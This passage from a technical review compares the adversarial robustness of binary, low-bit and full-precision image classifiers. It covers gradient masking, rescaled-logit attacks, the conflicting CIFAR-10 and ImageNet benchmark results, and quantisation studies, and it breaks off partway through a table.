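Hessian norm scaling chooses a separate $\beta$ for each image. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. The method tries 100 values of $\beta$ and picks the one that makes the Hessian largest, on the reasoning that a gradient that responds strongly to small changes can't be stuck at zero. For a two-class network made of linear pieces, the best $\beta$ shrinks the gap to about 2.4, whatever it was before. A gap of 120 therefore gives a $\beta$ of 0.02 and an error of about 8%.

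Neither method takes much time. FGSM took 0.015 seconds to generate one image in its original form, 0.016 with Jacobian scaling and 0.093 with Hessian scaling.

### Rescaled attacks on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after Jacobian scaling. Hessian scaling gave similar results. The attack budget is 8 grey levels for ℓ∞ and 120 for ℓ2 (about 0.47 on the 0–1 scale).

| Network | FGSM | FGSM, rescaled | PGD (ℓ∞) | PGD (ℓ∞), rescaled | PGD (ℓ2) | PGD (ℓ2), rescaled |
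|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 7.62% | 5.55% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.12% | 0.09% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights only | 40.49% | 3.46% | 26.98% | 0.00% | 55.68% | 0.05% |
| ResNet-18, fully binary | 40.84% | 19.46% | 8.57% | 0.03% | 25.24% | 2.33% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 11.01% | 10.04% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 2.23% | 0.78% |
| VGG-16, binary weights only | 57.55% | 4.00% | 47.32% | 0.00% | 56.66% | 0.35% |
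| VGG-16, fully binary | 79.92% | 15.96% | 78.01% | 0.01% | 85.62% | 0.49% |

Rescaling removes nearly all the accuracy that binary networks keep under ℓ∞ PGD. It needs no larger budget or extra steps, so the original attack was missing adversarial images that existed within its budget. Gupta and Ajanthan also tried many step sizes for the original attack, and none reduced a binary network's accuracy to zero.

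The FGSM results distinguish the two kinds of masking that Galloway and colleagues suspected. Before rescaling, the two binary versions of ResNet-18 have almost the same accuracy under FGSM. After rescaling, accuracy drops to 3% for the version with only its weights binarized, below the full-precision network, while the fully binary version stays at 19%. The weights-only version has exact gradients, so an attack can use them once rescaling makes the error signal usable. The fully binary version has sign functions between its layers, and rescaling the logits can't make their substitute gradient more accurate. The ℓ2 results show the same difference, and a fully binary ResNet-50 still has 6.7% accuracy under rescaled ℓ2 PGD, compared with 0.07% for its full-precision counterpart.

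Gupta and Ajanthan argue that inaccurate gradients aren't the cause, because binary networks can learn from scratch with the same substitute. This isn't a strong argument, because training averages over many images and thousands of steps, so it can tolerate errors that matter a great deal to an attacker with one image and one step. Their measurements fit the vanishing-gradient explanation better for the ResNet-18 with binary weights only than for the fully binary one. Before rescaling, many entries of the gradient were exactly zero in the weights-only network, but practically none were in the fully binary network, whose error signal was on average no smaller than that of the full-precision network. Rescaling still made the attack on the fully binary network far stronger, perhaps because it corrected rounding errors or gave more weight to other wrong classes.

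Other attacks on the fully binary ResNet-18 confirm that it is harder to test. Croce and Hein designed a loss that doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by the same number:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. With this loss, ordinary PGD reduced the network with binary weights only to 0% accuracy, as good as the rescaled attack. The fully binary network kept 4.6%. It also kept 6.3% under Croce and Hein's self-tuning version of PGD and 21.5% under Square, although the rescaled attack left only 0.03%. So a query attack that ignores gradients can overstate the robustness of a fully binary network even more than a gradient attack does.

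### Binary networks of the usual ImageNet design

On ImageNet, Gupta and Ajanthan saw no such masking. Ordinary FGSM and PGD already succeeded completely, so rescaling the logits made no difference.

Although they give no figures, this fits the other evidence well. Binary ImageNet networks usually have scaling factors, and a scaling factor removed the false robustness on MNIST. The networks' full-precision last layer should help too. ResNet-18's last layer has 512 inputs, so if inputs and weights were all +1 or −1 and nothing rescaled the result, each logit would be a whole number between −512 and 512, and gaps of more than 100 between logits could easily arise. A full-precision layer can learn to produce moderate logits. Binary ImageNet networks also have 1,000 classes and misclassify around 40% of clean images, so they are unlikely to assign a probability of exactly 1 very often.

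Gupta and Ajanthan's result is the best available reason to think that vanishing gradients don't explain binary networks' lead in the ImageNet benchmarks. But it may not apply to the 2016 method, which has the largest lead. Like ReCU and the plain binary network on MNIST, that method has no scaling factors.

The published ImageNet results provide evidence on most of the five signs, mainly from the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues:

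| Sign of masking | Present in binary ImageNet networks? |
|---|---|
| One step works better than many | No, PGD does more damage than FGSM at 0.003 |
| Black-box works better than white-box | No at 0.03, untested at 0.003 |
| Unlimited changes leave some images safe | No, accuracy is already zero at 0.03 |
| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | Untested |
| A larger budget doesn't help | No, accuracy falls to zero between 0.003 and 0.03 |

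A defence can show none of the five signs of gradient masking and still rely on it. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes one such defence, which adds random noise to the weights. On 100 ImageNet classes, the noise raised an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 65.4% to 70.3%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step to cancel out the noise, accuracy fell to 62.7%, lower than without the defence. Binary networks with fixed weights have no noise to average out, but they could also have a weakness that the five signs don't reveal.

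### Why the budget matters

Gupta and Ajanthan report complete attack success on ImageNet, which seems to conflict with the benchmarks, where binary networks keep some accuracy under PGD. The most likely explanation is that Gupta and Ajanthan allowed larger changes to the images. They don't state their limit for ImageNet, but it was 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Zhao and colleagues' binary networks keep some accuracy when the limit is less than one grey level, and many images may have no adversarial version that close.

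That accuracy could also come from masking, because an inaccurate gradient does more harm to an attack with a small budget than to one with a large budget. Suppose that a score depends about equally on all the pixel values, and that the substitute gradient has the right sign for three-quarters of them. The quarter that move in the wrong direction cancel out part of the effect, which leaves

$$0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$$

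of the shift that a perfect gradient would give. The attacker therefore needs twice the budget. If an image has an adversarial version half a grey level away, this attack will find one only at a full level. It will fail at 0.003, which makes the network look robust, and succeed easily at 8 levels.

So an attack can succeed on every image at an ordinary perturbation budget even if gradient masking substantially weakens it at a tiny one. Rescaling the logits wouldn't reveal this masking, because it repairs the error signal but doesn't change the substitute gradient. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) describes a similar pattern in 2-bit and 4-bit networks, which keep more accuracy than full-precision networks at small budgets but lose it more steeply as the budget grows. It attributes their advantage at small budgets to distorted gradients.

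PGD's slow progress against binary networks in the benchmarks is what one would expect from such a gradient. Athalye and colleagues used substitute gradients to attack defences that had no usable gradient, and found that these attacks often needed more steps because each step was slightly wrong. They ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long an attack took to stop improving. The longest published PGD attack on binary ImageNet networks used 50 steps.

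### Checks still missing on ImageNet

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to test for gradient masking in binary networks trained on ImageNet. The most useful test would be a transfer attack at 0.003, with Zhao and colleagues' seven binary networks as surrogates for one another. If images crafted on one of the other six reduced the 2016 method's accuracy more than a direct attack does, this would mean that the 2016 method's gradient weakens the direct attack.

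*AERIAL* (2026) ran this kind of test on 8-bit networks that interpret brain-wave recordings. A direct attack reduced one network's accuracy to 22.5%, and an attack crafted on its full-precision version reduced it to 22.7%. The two versions' gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.998, so there was no sign of masking. Binary networks would probably need binary surrogates for this test, because their gradients can differ greatly from those of full-precision networks.

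Attackers could also use a different substitute gradient from the one used in training, since a smoother or steeper curve might give a better direction. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack became much weaker or failed completely when they replaced the original function on the forward pass as well as the backward pass. An attack on a binary network would therefore compute the output with the real sign functions and use substitutes only for the gradient. It would try several substitutes, and an image would count as safe only if the attack failed with all of them.

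Running PGD with more steps and more random starts would show whether it has reached its limit. Random sampling would be the simplest test. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget, which would take a lot of compute for 1,000 images but little for 20. Researchers could also report how many entries of the gradient are exactly zero, which doesn't require another attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating masking as a matter of degree and proposes several ways to measure it. That would suit the seven binarisation methods, which may mask their gradients to different extents.

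*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still the standard tool for testing robustness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that, at ordinary perturbation budgets, it reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to less than 10% accuracy, so it would have to run at very small budgets to be informative here. The accuracy it measures could still be too high, because two of its four attacks overestimated the robustness of the fully binary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adding PGD with rescaled logits would therefore be a sensible precaution.

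Methods designed for binary arithmetic could in principle avoid gradients, but they don't yet work at ImageNet scale. Gupta and Ajanthan compared their rescaled attack with IPROP, a combinatorial attack on binary networks, using a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 units. The rescaled attack changed more predictions at every budget, and IPROP was too slow for larger networks. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses special hardware to search for adversarial images without gradients. It found some for binary networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in images of up to 28×28 pixels, but an ImageNet crop has 192 times as many input values as an image of that size.

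## Why results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet point in opposite directions

Zhao and colleagues found that binary networks resist gradient attacks better than full-precision networks on ImageNet but worse on CIFAR-10. The dataset alone can't explain this difference, because other researchers found binary networks more resistant on CIFAR-10 too. The most unusual result is that Zhao and colleagues' full-precision CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks that usually defeat undefended networks almost completely.

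### Binary networks behind on CIFAR-10

The table gives normalised accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with a budget of 0.03 for the ℓ∞ attacks and 0.5 for the ℓ2 attacks. (For ReCU, Zhao and colleagues print an average of 6.08%, but its five scores average 4.70%.)

| Network | FGSM (ℓ∞) | PGD (ℓ∞) | DeepFool (ℓ∞) | PGD (ℓ2) | Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
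| Full precision | 56.68% | 7.87% | 36.97% | 25.17% | 34.11% | 32.16% |
| 2016 method | 37.66% | 2.83% | 9.45% | 11.35% | 21.38% | 16.53% |
| XNOR-Net | 36.38% | 2.47% | 14.99% | 12.64% | 19.14% | 17.13% |
| DoReFa-Net | 30.43% | 0.96% | 5.37% | 7.15% | 19.16% | 12.61% |
| Bi-Real Net | 38.59% | 1.90% | 11.63% | 9.59% | 19.96% | 16.33% |
| XNOR-Net++ | 43.56% | 4.64% | 15.16% | 15.62% | 24.90% | 20.77% |
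| ReActNet | 25.98% | 0.00% | 8.00% | 2.21% | 11.04% | 9.45% |
| ReCU | 14.54% | 0.00% | 1.37% | 1.04% | 6.56% | 4.70% |

The full-precision network scored highest under every attack on CIFAR-10 but lowest under every attack on ImageNet, where it averaged 14% and the binary networks averaged 27% to 51%.

The ranking of the binary methods also differs between the two datasets. XNOR-Net++ is the best of the seven under all five attacks on CIFAR-10 but the worst under four of the five on ImageNet. An explanation that treats all binary networks alike is therefore incomplete.

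Query attacks give mixed results on CIFAR-10, where Zhao and colleagues used 500 images. On average across the three score-based attacks, the full-precision network keeps 27.9% of its correct answers, and five of the seven binary networks keep less. Under the Boundary attack, the binary networks keep 68% to 75%, and the full-precision network keeps 64%. Both results reverse the ImageNet pattern, in which Boundary was the only query attack that favoured full precision.

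### Binary networks ahead on CIFAR-10

Vemparala and colleagues tested two small classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, using PGD with a budget of 2 grey levels and averaging over five runs. The full-precision ResNet-56 fell below chance accuracy within ten steps, but its XNOR-Net version never did, even with up to 1,000 steps. Binary networks also did better under GenAttack and under LocalSearch, a query attack that changes a few pixels at a time and builds on the changes that work. The Carlini–Wagner attack quickly broke every network.

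The same study also tested full-precision networks trained by distillation at a temperature of 30. A distilled ResNet-56 lasted 40 steps under PGD, about four times as long as the ordinary one, but Carlini–Wagner broke it too. Vemparala and colleagues attribute the distilled networks' resistance to saturated gradients, which Carlini–Wagner avoids by using the logits. The XNOR-Net version of ResNet-56 also resisted PGD but not Carlini–Wagner, so gradient masking may explain much of its lead.

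Other researchers tested CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of about 8 grey levels, almost the same as Zhao and colleagues used. The figures below are absolute accuracies, and all the binary networks have binary weights and activations. Bernhard and colleagues used PGD without the random start.

| Study and network | FGSM, full precision | FGSM, binary | PGD, full precision | PGD, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
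| Zhao and colleagues, ResNet-18 (2016 method) | 53.1% | 34.2% | 7.4% | 2.6% |
| Gupta and Ajanthan, ResNet-18 | 7.6% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| Gupta and Ajanthan, ResNet-50 | 21.6% | 33.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Gupta and Ajanthan, DenseNet-121 | 11.4% | 37.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Gupta and Ajanthan, VGG-16 | 11.0% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 78.0% |
| Bernhard and colleagues, plain convolutional network | 12% | 66% | 7% | 66% |

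Under FGSM, the binary network is more accurate than the full-precision one in every row except the first. In the first two rows, the binary ResNet-18 networks have fairly similar accuracies, 34% and 41%, while the full-precision ones have 53% and 8%. Most of the disagreement about ResNet-18 under FGSM therefore comes from the full-precision networks.

### An unusually robust full-precision network

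Zhao and colleagues report 7.87% normalised accuracy for this network under PGD, but in a separate comparison of defences they report 12.79% for what seems to be the same undefended network and attack. The two FGSM figures match exactly. The five-point gap under PGD is too large to be chance with 10,000 test images, so the attack settings probably differed.

Overconfidence, with predicted probabilities of almost exactly 1, may also have masked the network's gradients. This can happen at full precision too. Rescaling the logits lowered the accuracy of Gupta and Ajanthan's full-precision ResNet-50 under FGSM attack from 21.6% to 6.1%.

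Differences in training could have made the CIFAR-10 network more confident than the ImageNet one. Zhao and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network for 80 epochs with Adam and the ImageNet network for 120 epochs with stochastic gradient descent. They list weight decay only for ImageNet. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which helps keep the logits small. In a binary layer, it shrinks only the real-valued copies of the weights used in training, so its absence on CIFAR-10 could have affected the full-precision network more than the binary ones.

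Some evidence counts against this explanation. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner don't depend on the saturated probabilities, yet the full-precision network also does better against them. NATTACK uses no gradients and leaves that network with 7.1% normalised accuracy, compared with 1.3% for the 2016 method. Square leaves it with 17% absolute accuracy, whereas Gupta and Ajanthan's full-precision ResNet-18 kept only 0.55%. Perhaps Zhao and colleagues' network really was harder to fool. Their attacks may also have been generally weak, since Carlini–Wagner did less damage than PGD at the same ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 as well.

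### Binarisation method and scaling factors

The binarisation method alone doesn't determine how accurate a network stays under attack. Bernhard and colleagues binarised their network with the same 2016 method used for the network in the first row of the table above, but theirs kept 66% accuracy under repeated FGSM steps and the other kept 2.6% under PGD.

Architecture may matter more. The two binary networks that resist attack best, VGG-16 and the plain convolutional network, are simple chains of layers. ResNets and DenseNets have connections that skip layers, and all of their binary versions in the table fall below 9% accuracy under PGD. These connections let the gradient bypass some of the sign functions, which would make the attack more effective. No one has tested this by adding and removing the connections in an otherwise identical binary network.

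Scaling factors explain less of the reversal. On MNIST, adding a scaling factor removed the binary network's apparent robustness. Zhao and colleagues follow the implementations of Qin and colleagues, who list the 2016 method as the only one of the seven without scaling factors. (Qin and colleagues list one per channel for ReCU, but Zhao and colleagues' formula for ReCU has none.) If missing factors caused masking, the 2016 method should stand out on CIFAR-10, where confident predictions are easier to reach. But its average is only the third highest among the binary networks on CIFAR-10, and it is by far the highest on ImageNet.

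Vemparala and colleagues suggest that ABC-Net is easier to attack than XNOR-Net because its several scaling factors bring it closer to a full-precision network. This fits their results for ResNet-56. But the XNOR-Net version of ResNet-20 fell below chance after 20 steps, while two of the three ABC-Net versions stayed above chance for about 60.

Small design choices elsewhere in the network can also create masking. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) compared two activation functions in adversarially trained 2-bit networks. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, the network was 71.0% accurate under white-box attack but only 61.6% accurate under black-box attack, which suggests masking because white-box attacks normally lower accuracy more. With ReLU6, which limits values to between 0 and 6, accuracy was 48.9% under white-box attack and 59.4% under black-box attack.

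### Different budgets for different datasets

The ℓ∞ budget in Zhao and colleagues' white-box comparison is ten times larger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. This could affect the ranking if binary networks withstand small changes well and larger ones badly. Qin and colleagues describe a possible mechanism, in which rounding removes a disturbance too small to push a value across a threshold but amplifies one large enough to do so.

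FGSM results on CIFAR-10 fit this account. Vemparala and colleagues found that the XNOR-Net version of ResNet-56 was the most robust of their ResNet-56 networks at budgets up to 4 grey levels, but the second least robust at larger budgets. Their XNOR-Net result at larger budgets agrees with that of Zhao and colleagues, who used a budget of nearly 8 levels.

The same nominal budget also has different effects on images of different sizes. Suppose the loss has gradient entries $g_1, \dots, g_d$ for the $d$ pixel values. To a first approximation, the largest increase in loss that an attacker can cause is

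$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| \quad\text{for } \ell_\infty, \qquad \varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}\quad\text{for } \ell_2.$$

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the sum on the left grows as $\sqrt d$. An ImageNet crop has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ℓ∞ budget should do about seven times as much damage. By that measure, a budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 0.004 on ImageNet, close to the 0.003 that Zhao and colleagues used.

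If the gradient entries are of similar size, each must shrink as $1/\sqrt d$, and the effect of an ℓ2 attack doesn't depend on image size. But at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the full-precision network keeps 25% of its correct answers on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, while the 2016 method keeps 11% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on ImageNet. Image size explains neither difference under this approximation, though training could alter the relationship.

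Attack budgets can't be the whole explanation either, because Zhao and colleagues also plotted accuracy over a range of budgets. The full-precision network stayed ahead on CIFAR-10, except against XNOR-Net under the Carlini–Wagner attack at small ℓ2 budgets.

### Ten-class ImageNet experiments

To look for the cause, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-10, a dataset with as many classes and images as CIFAR-10. Each of its ten classes, such as fish, dog or spider, combines five ImageNet classes. They trained full-precision and binary networks on it, using only the 2016 method, and attacked them only with PGD. They published the results as curves, without exact numbers.

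| What they varied | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Images per class | 6,000, 3,000, 1,200 | Full precision ahead at 6,000; binary ahead at 1,200 |
| Image size | 224×224, 128×128, 32×32 | Full precision ahead at every size |
| Network width | full, 1/4, 1/8 | Full precision ahead at full width; nearly level at 1/4; binary ahead at 1/8 |

Large photographs don't by themselves favour binary networks. With ten classes and plenty of images, the full-precision network resists attacks better than the binary one on ImageNet photographs, as it does on CIFAR-10.

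The experiment with fewer images is harder to interpret. It matches ImageNet's number of images per class, but the smallest version contains only 12,000 images, about a hundredth of ImageNet. If the number of epochs stayed the same, the networks also trained for only a fifth as many steps as on the full ImageNet-10. The result might therefore reflect too little data or too little training, and networks trained on all of ImageNet don't typically have either problem.

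Zhao and colleagues couldn't collect 6,000 images for each of many classes, so they narrowed the networks instead, reasoning that a large number of classes also strains a network's capacity. But narrowing a binary network also makes its layers coarser, which adding classes doesn't do. A sum of $n$ products, each +1 or −1, can take $n+1$ different values. The first 3×3 binary layers of a standard ResNet-18 add up 576 products, which gives 577 possible sums. At one-eighth width, there are only 73.

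Network width helps to reconcile the two benchmarks' results on CIFAR-10. Vemparala and colleagues tested ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, which normally start with 16 filters per layer, a quarter as many as ResNet-18. Zhao and colleagues found that full precision loses its lead in narrower networks.

On MNIST, width had the opposite effect. When Galloway and colleagues widened their networks from 64 to 256 filters in the first layer, the accuracy of the binary network with a scaling factor rose from 56% to 73% under FGSM at the smallest perturbation budget. The full-precision network stayed at about 74%, so full precision had a larger advantage in the narrower networks.

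### Confidence as a common cause

The full-precision network's confidence could explain the effects of both data and width on ImageNet-10. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) trained ordinary full-precision networks on increasing amounts of data from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding generated images once the real ones ran out. As the amount of data grew, robustness first fell and then rose, while the networks' probabilities approached 1 and their gradients shrank towards zero.

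At least part of the later rise in robustness may be real, because robustness to the Carlini–Wagner attack eventually rose as well. Sun and colleagues consider the rise real because they added no defence that interferes with gradients, but an undefended network can also mask its gradients by being overconfident.

Their width experiment gives more reason for suspicion. Wider networks had smaller gradients and did better against FGSM and PGD, but worse against Carlini–Wagner. If the same thing happened on ImageNet-10, fewer images or a narrower network would have made the full-precision network less confident and PGD more effective against it. The binary network could then have outperformed it without becoming any more robust.

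Sun and colleagues also varied the number of classes directly. Full-precision networks became more vulnerable as the number grew towards ten, which supports Zhao and colleagues' idea that adding classes makes these networks less robust. But Sun and colleagues tested no binary networks, so it is unknown whether adding classes affects those less.

### An experiment to decide between the explanations

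An easy first step would be to attack Zhao and colleagues' eight CIFAR-10 networks again, using PGD with rescaled logits and many more steps. The accuracy of all eight might well fall to zero at a budget of 0.03. In that case, a better measure would be the smallest budget at which each network loses half of its correct answers. If the full-precision network no longer needs a larger budget than the binary ones, its lead on CIFAR-10 came from weak attacks.

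If its lead survives, researchers could next vary the number of classes directly by training both kinds of network on 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes with 1,200 images in each. ImageNet has almost enough images for this. Keeping 10 classes but raising the number of images in each to 6,000 would show the effect of more data per class. All the networks would need the same width, optimiser and number of training steps, and each would need to be trained several times. The experiment should include the 2016 method, which has the largest lead on ImageNet, and XNOR-Net++, which has the highest average of the seven binary networks on CIFAR-10 but the second lowest on ImageNet.

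If the number of classes matters, binary networks should do better relative to full-precision networks as the number of classes rises from 10 to 1,000, even under the strongest attack on each network. If confidence is the cause, this relative improvement should appear under ordinary PGD but not when the attack rescales the logits. If inaccurate substitute gradients are the cause, the binary networks' lead should shrink when the attacker uses images crafted on other binary networks.

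## How binary networks compare with 2-bit to 8-bit networks

On ImageNet, networks with 2-bit or 4-bit weights and activations also resist very small changes better than full-precision networks do. There is only limited evidence, however, that robustness rises steadily as the number of bits falls, with binary networks the most robust. The largest low-bit benchmark includes no binary network, and an ImageNet study that tested both binary and 2-bit networks found the 2-bit network no more robust than the full-precision one.

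### From 8 bits down to 2

In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two smaller architectures, RegNetX-600M and MobileNetV2, at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits. Of the three quantisation methods they used, DoReFa-Net rounds to fixed levels, PACT also learns where to clip the activations, and LSQ learns the spacing between levels. Each low-bit network started from its trained full-precision counterpart.

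They attacked all of these networks at small, medium and large budgets. Accuracy fell almost to zero at the medium and large budgets, so only the small budget shows how the networks differ. For ℓ∞ attacks, the small budget was half a grey level, about two-thirds of the budget in Zhao and colleagues' comparison of binary networks. The table gives absolute accuracies for ResNet-18. The last column counts an image as correct only if FGSM, PGD under three norms and AutoAttack all fail.

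| Version of ResNet-18 | Clean | FGSM | PGD (ℓ∞) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 71.06% | 26.36% | 13.96% | 1.30% |
| DoReFa-Net, 8-bit | 71.51% | 25.79% | 13.03% | 1.49% |
| DoReFa-Net, 6-bit | 71.15% | 26.06% | 13.57% | 1.11% |
| DoReFa-Net, 4-bit | 70.60% | 31.50% | 19.39% | 2.86% |
| DoReFa-Net, 2-bit | 62.31% | 37.66% | 26.61% | 5.55% |
| LSQ, 8-bit | 71.31% | 31.07% | 16.21% | 1.36% |
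| LSQ, 6-bit | 71.10% | 32.24% | 17.54% | 1.49% |
| LSQ, 4-bit | 70.52% | 35.95% | 21.27% | 1.78% |
| LSQ, 2-bit | 65.97% | 46.85% | 33.01% | 3.73% |

PGD accuracy changes little at 8 and 6 bits, but at 2 bits it is about twice the full-precision figure. The gap is wider when PGD accuracy is measured as a share of clean accuracy. The full-precision network keeps 19.6% of its correct answers under PGD, compared with 42.7% for 2-bit DoReFa-Net and 50.0% for 2-bit LSQ.

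The low-bit networks had extra training that the full-precision one didn't. This can't explain much of the gain on ResNet-18, because the 8-bit networks also had extra training and barely improved. It may explain more of the gain on MobileNetV2, where PGD accuracy rises from 8.8% at full precision to 20.4% with 8-bit LSQ, even though rounding to 8 bits should hardly matter.

PGD also gives a misleading ranking of the methods. LSQ does better than DoReFa-Net under PGD at both 2 and 4 bits, but worse when the results of all the attacks are combined. Xiao and colleagues note that LSQ is more vulnerable to AutoAttack, so PGD probably missed more adversarial images on the LSQ networks than on the DoReFa-Net ones. The combined accuracy is an upper limit on robustness, as any accuracy under attack is, although Xiao and colleagues call it a lower bound.

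A 4-bit ResNet-50 with PACT has the highest combined accuracy in the benchmark, at 13.7%, compared with 11.1% for the 2-bit LSQ version and 3.0% for the full-precision network. The 4-bit network also matches full precision on clean images, with 76.8% against 76.6%. A designer could therefore get some resistance to tiny changes at 4 bits without the loss of clean accuracy seen in binary networks.

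### Noise, weather and resizing

Xiao and colleagues also tested image changes not designed to fool a network, and networks with fewer bits were less robust to them. The tests covered 15 natural corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They also included sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes gradually, and variations in the software that decodes and resizes the photographs. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 quantized with DoReFa-Net.

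| Test | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average of 15 corruptions | 32.78% | 31.70% | 30.88% | 23.30% |
| Accuracy, impulse noise | 19.76% | 17.88% | 16.94% | 9.26% |
| Accuracy, brightness change | 60.05% | 60.20% | 59.41% | 50.16% |
| Accuracy, nearest-neighbour resizing | 69.15% | 65.88% | 65.03% | 54.77% |
| Prediction changes between frames, all sequences | 9.8% | 10.6% | 15.2% | 28.3% |
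| Prediction changes between frames, brightness | 3.9% | 4.6% | 10.5% | 23.3% |

Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the 2-bit network's losses. Averaged over the corruptions, the 2-bit network loses 62.6% of its correct answers, compared with 53.9% for the full-precision network. For many products, this result would matter more than the results on adversarial attacks, because a device with a camera will encounter noise and poor light every day but may never be attacked.

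As brightness slowly changes across the frame sequences, the 4-bit network's prediction changes 2.7 times as often as the full-precision network's, even though their clean accuracies are almost equal. If low-bit networks resisted PGD simply because rounding absorbs small changes, the 4-bit network's predictions should be steadier from one frame to the next. The result fits a jagged function, which a gradient attack finds hard to follow, better than a flat one. However, the frames probably differ by more than half a grey level, so rounding could still absorb the smallest changes.

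### Extending the trend to 1 bit

Nine of the twelve 2-bit networks failed to converge, so the trend at 2 bits is based on two versions of ResNet-18 and one of ResNet-50.

Extending results from 2-bit to 8-bit networks to 1 bit assumes that a binary network behaves like a coarser 2-bit one. A 2-bit DoReFa-Net activation can be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so it still distinguishes weak signals from strong ones, whereas the sign function in a binary network discards signal strength. The substitute gradient used in an attack also matches one large jump less well than several smaller ones, so accuracy under attack could rise at 1 bit simply because the attack gets weaker.

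In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, a 1-bit DoReFa-Net kept 10.6% of its correct answers under PGD, compared with 2.5% at full precision. In *RobustMQ*, the 2-bit version kept 42.7%, compared with 19.6% at full precision. The two studies used different attack budgets and training, so these figures can't show whether 1-bit networks are more robust than 2-bit ones.

### Networks built from several binary bases

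Frickenstein and colleagues did test binary and 2-bit networks side by side. Their main subject was ABC-Net, whose binary versions of the weights and activations they call bases:

$$\text{Conv}(W, A) \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_m \beta_n\, \text{Conv}(\operatorname{sign}(W_m), \operatorname{sign}(A_n)).$$

Here $M$ and $N$ are the numbers of weight and activation bases, and $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_n$ are learned scaling factors. A layer with three weight bases and three activation bases computes nine binary convolutions, which suitable hardware can run in parallel. The 4-bit and 2-bit networks use PACT. The table gives absolute accuracy on smaller images under the 20-step PGD attack also used on ImageNet.

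| Network | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1.02% | 4.75% | 0.90% |
| 4-bit | 1.49% | 2.43% | 0.95% |
| 2-bit | 3.94% | 2.46% | 1.56% |
| XNOR-Net | 9.93% | 17.23% | 6.76% |
| ABC-Net 1×1 | 11.10% | 9.04% | 4.08% |
| ABC-Net 3×1 | 14.28% | 11.07% | 3.94% |
| ABC-Net 1×3 | 9.09% | 9.83% | 2.76% |

Accuracy under attack rises steadily with fewer bits only for ResNet-20 and, more weakly, on CIFAR-100. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, the 4-bit and 2-bit networks are less accurate than the full-precision network, while every binary network is more accurate. On ImageNet, the 2-bit network's accuracy is 0.04%, compared with 0.07% for full precision and between 0.39% and 0.75% for the ABC-Nets. On 50,000 validation images, 0.04% is 20 images and 0.75% is 375.

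On ImageNet, ABC-Net 3×1 also needs about 12% fewer bit operations than the 2-bit network, but its clean accuracy is lower (56.2% compared with 60.0%).

Results on the smaller datasets give some support to the claim that extra weight bases help more than extra activation bases. Under attack, ResNet-20 keeps 14.3% accuracy with seven weight bases and one activation base, compared with 6.5% with one weight base and seven activation bases.

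Frickenstein and colleagues attribute the greater robustness of binary networks to the mismatch between the sign function and its substitute gradient, which they say forces an attacker to make larger changes to the image. They also say that the networks don't obscure their gradients, because the attack uses the straight-through estimator. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a poor gradient only makes the nearest adversarial image harder to find and doesn't move it further away.

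They also trained versions of ResNet-56 with FastAT, a quick form of adversarial training, and attacked them with a budget of 8. On CIFAR-10, the full-precision network classified 38.5% of attacked images correctly, the 2-bit network 46.0%, XNOR-Net 44.2% and ABC-Net 3×3 52.0%. ABC-Net 3×3's clean accuracy was only 2.4 points lower than the full-precision network's. The order was different on CIFAR-100, where the full-precision network scored 23.6% under attack, the 2-bit network 22.5%, XNOR-Net 27.3% and ABC-Net 3×3 26.7%. They did no adversarial training on ImageNet.

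### The opposite trend on CIFAR-10

In *Defensive Quantization*, fewer bits made a network easier to fool. The experiment attacked a Wide ResNet, a 28-layer network with many filters per layer, using FGSM to change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. It rounded only the activations, so its 1-bit network has full-precision weights and isn't a binary network in the usual sense. The last two columns show the same networks trained with a penalty meant to stop small changes from growing as they pass through the layers.

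| Activation bits | Clean | FGSM | Clean, with penalty | FGSM, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
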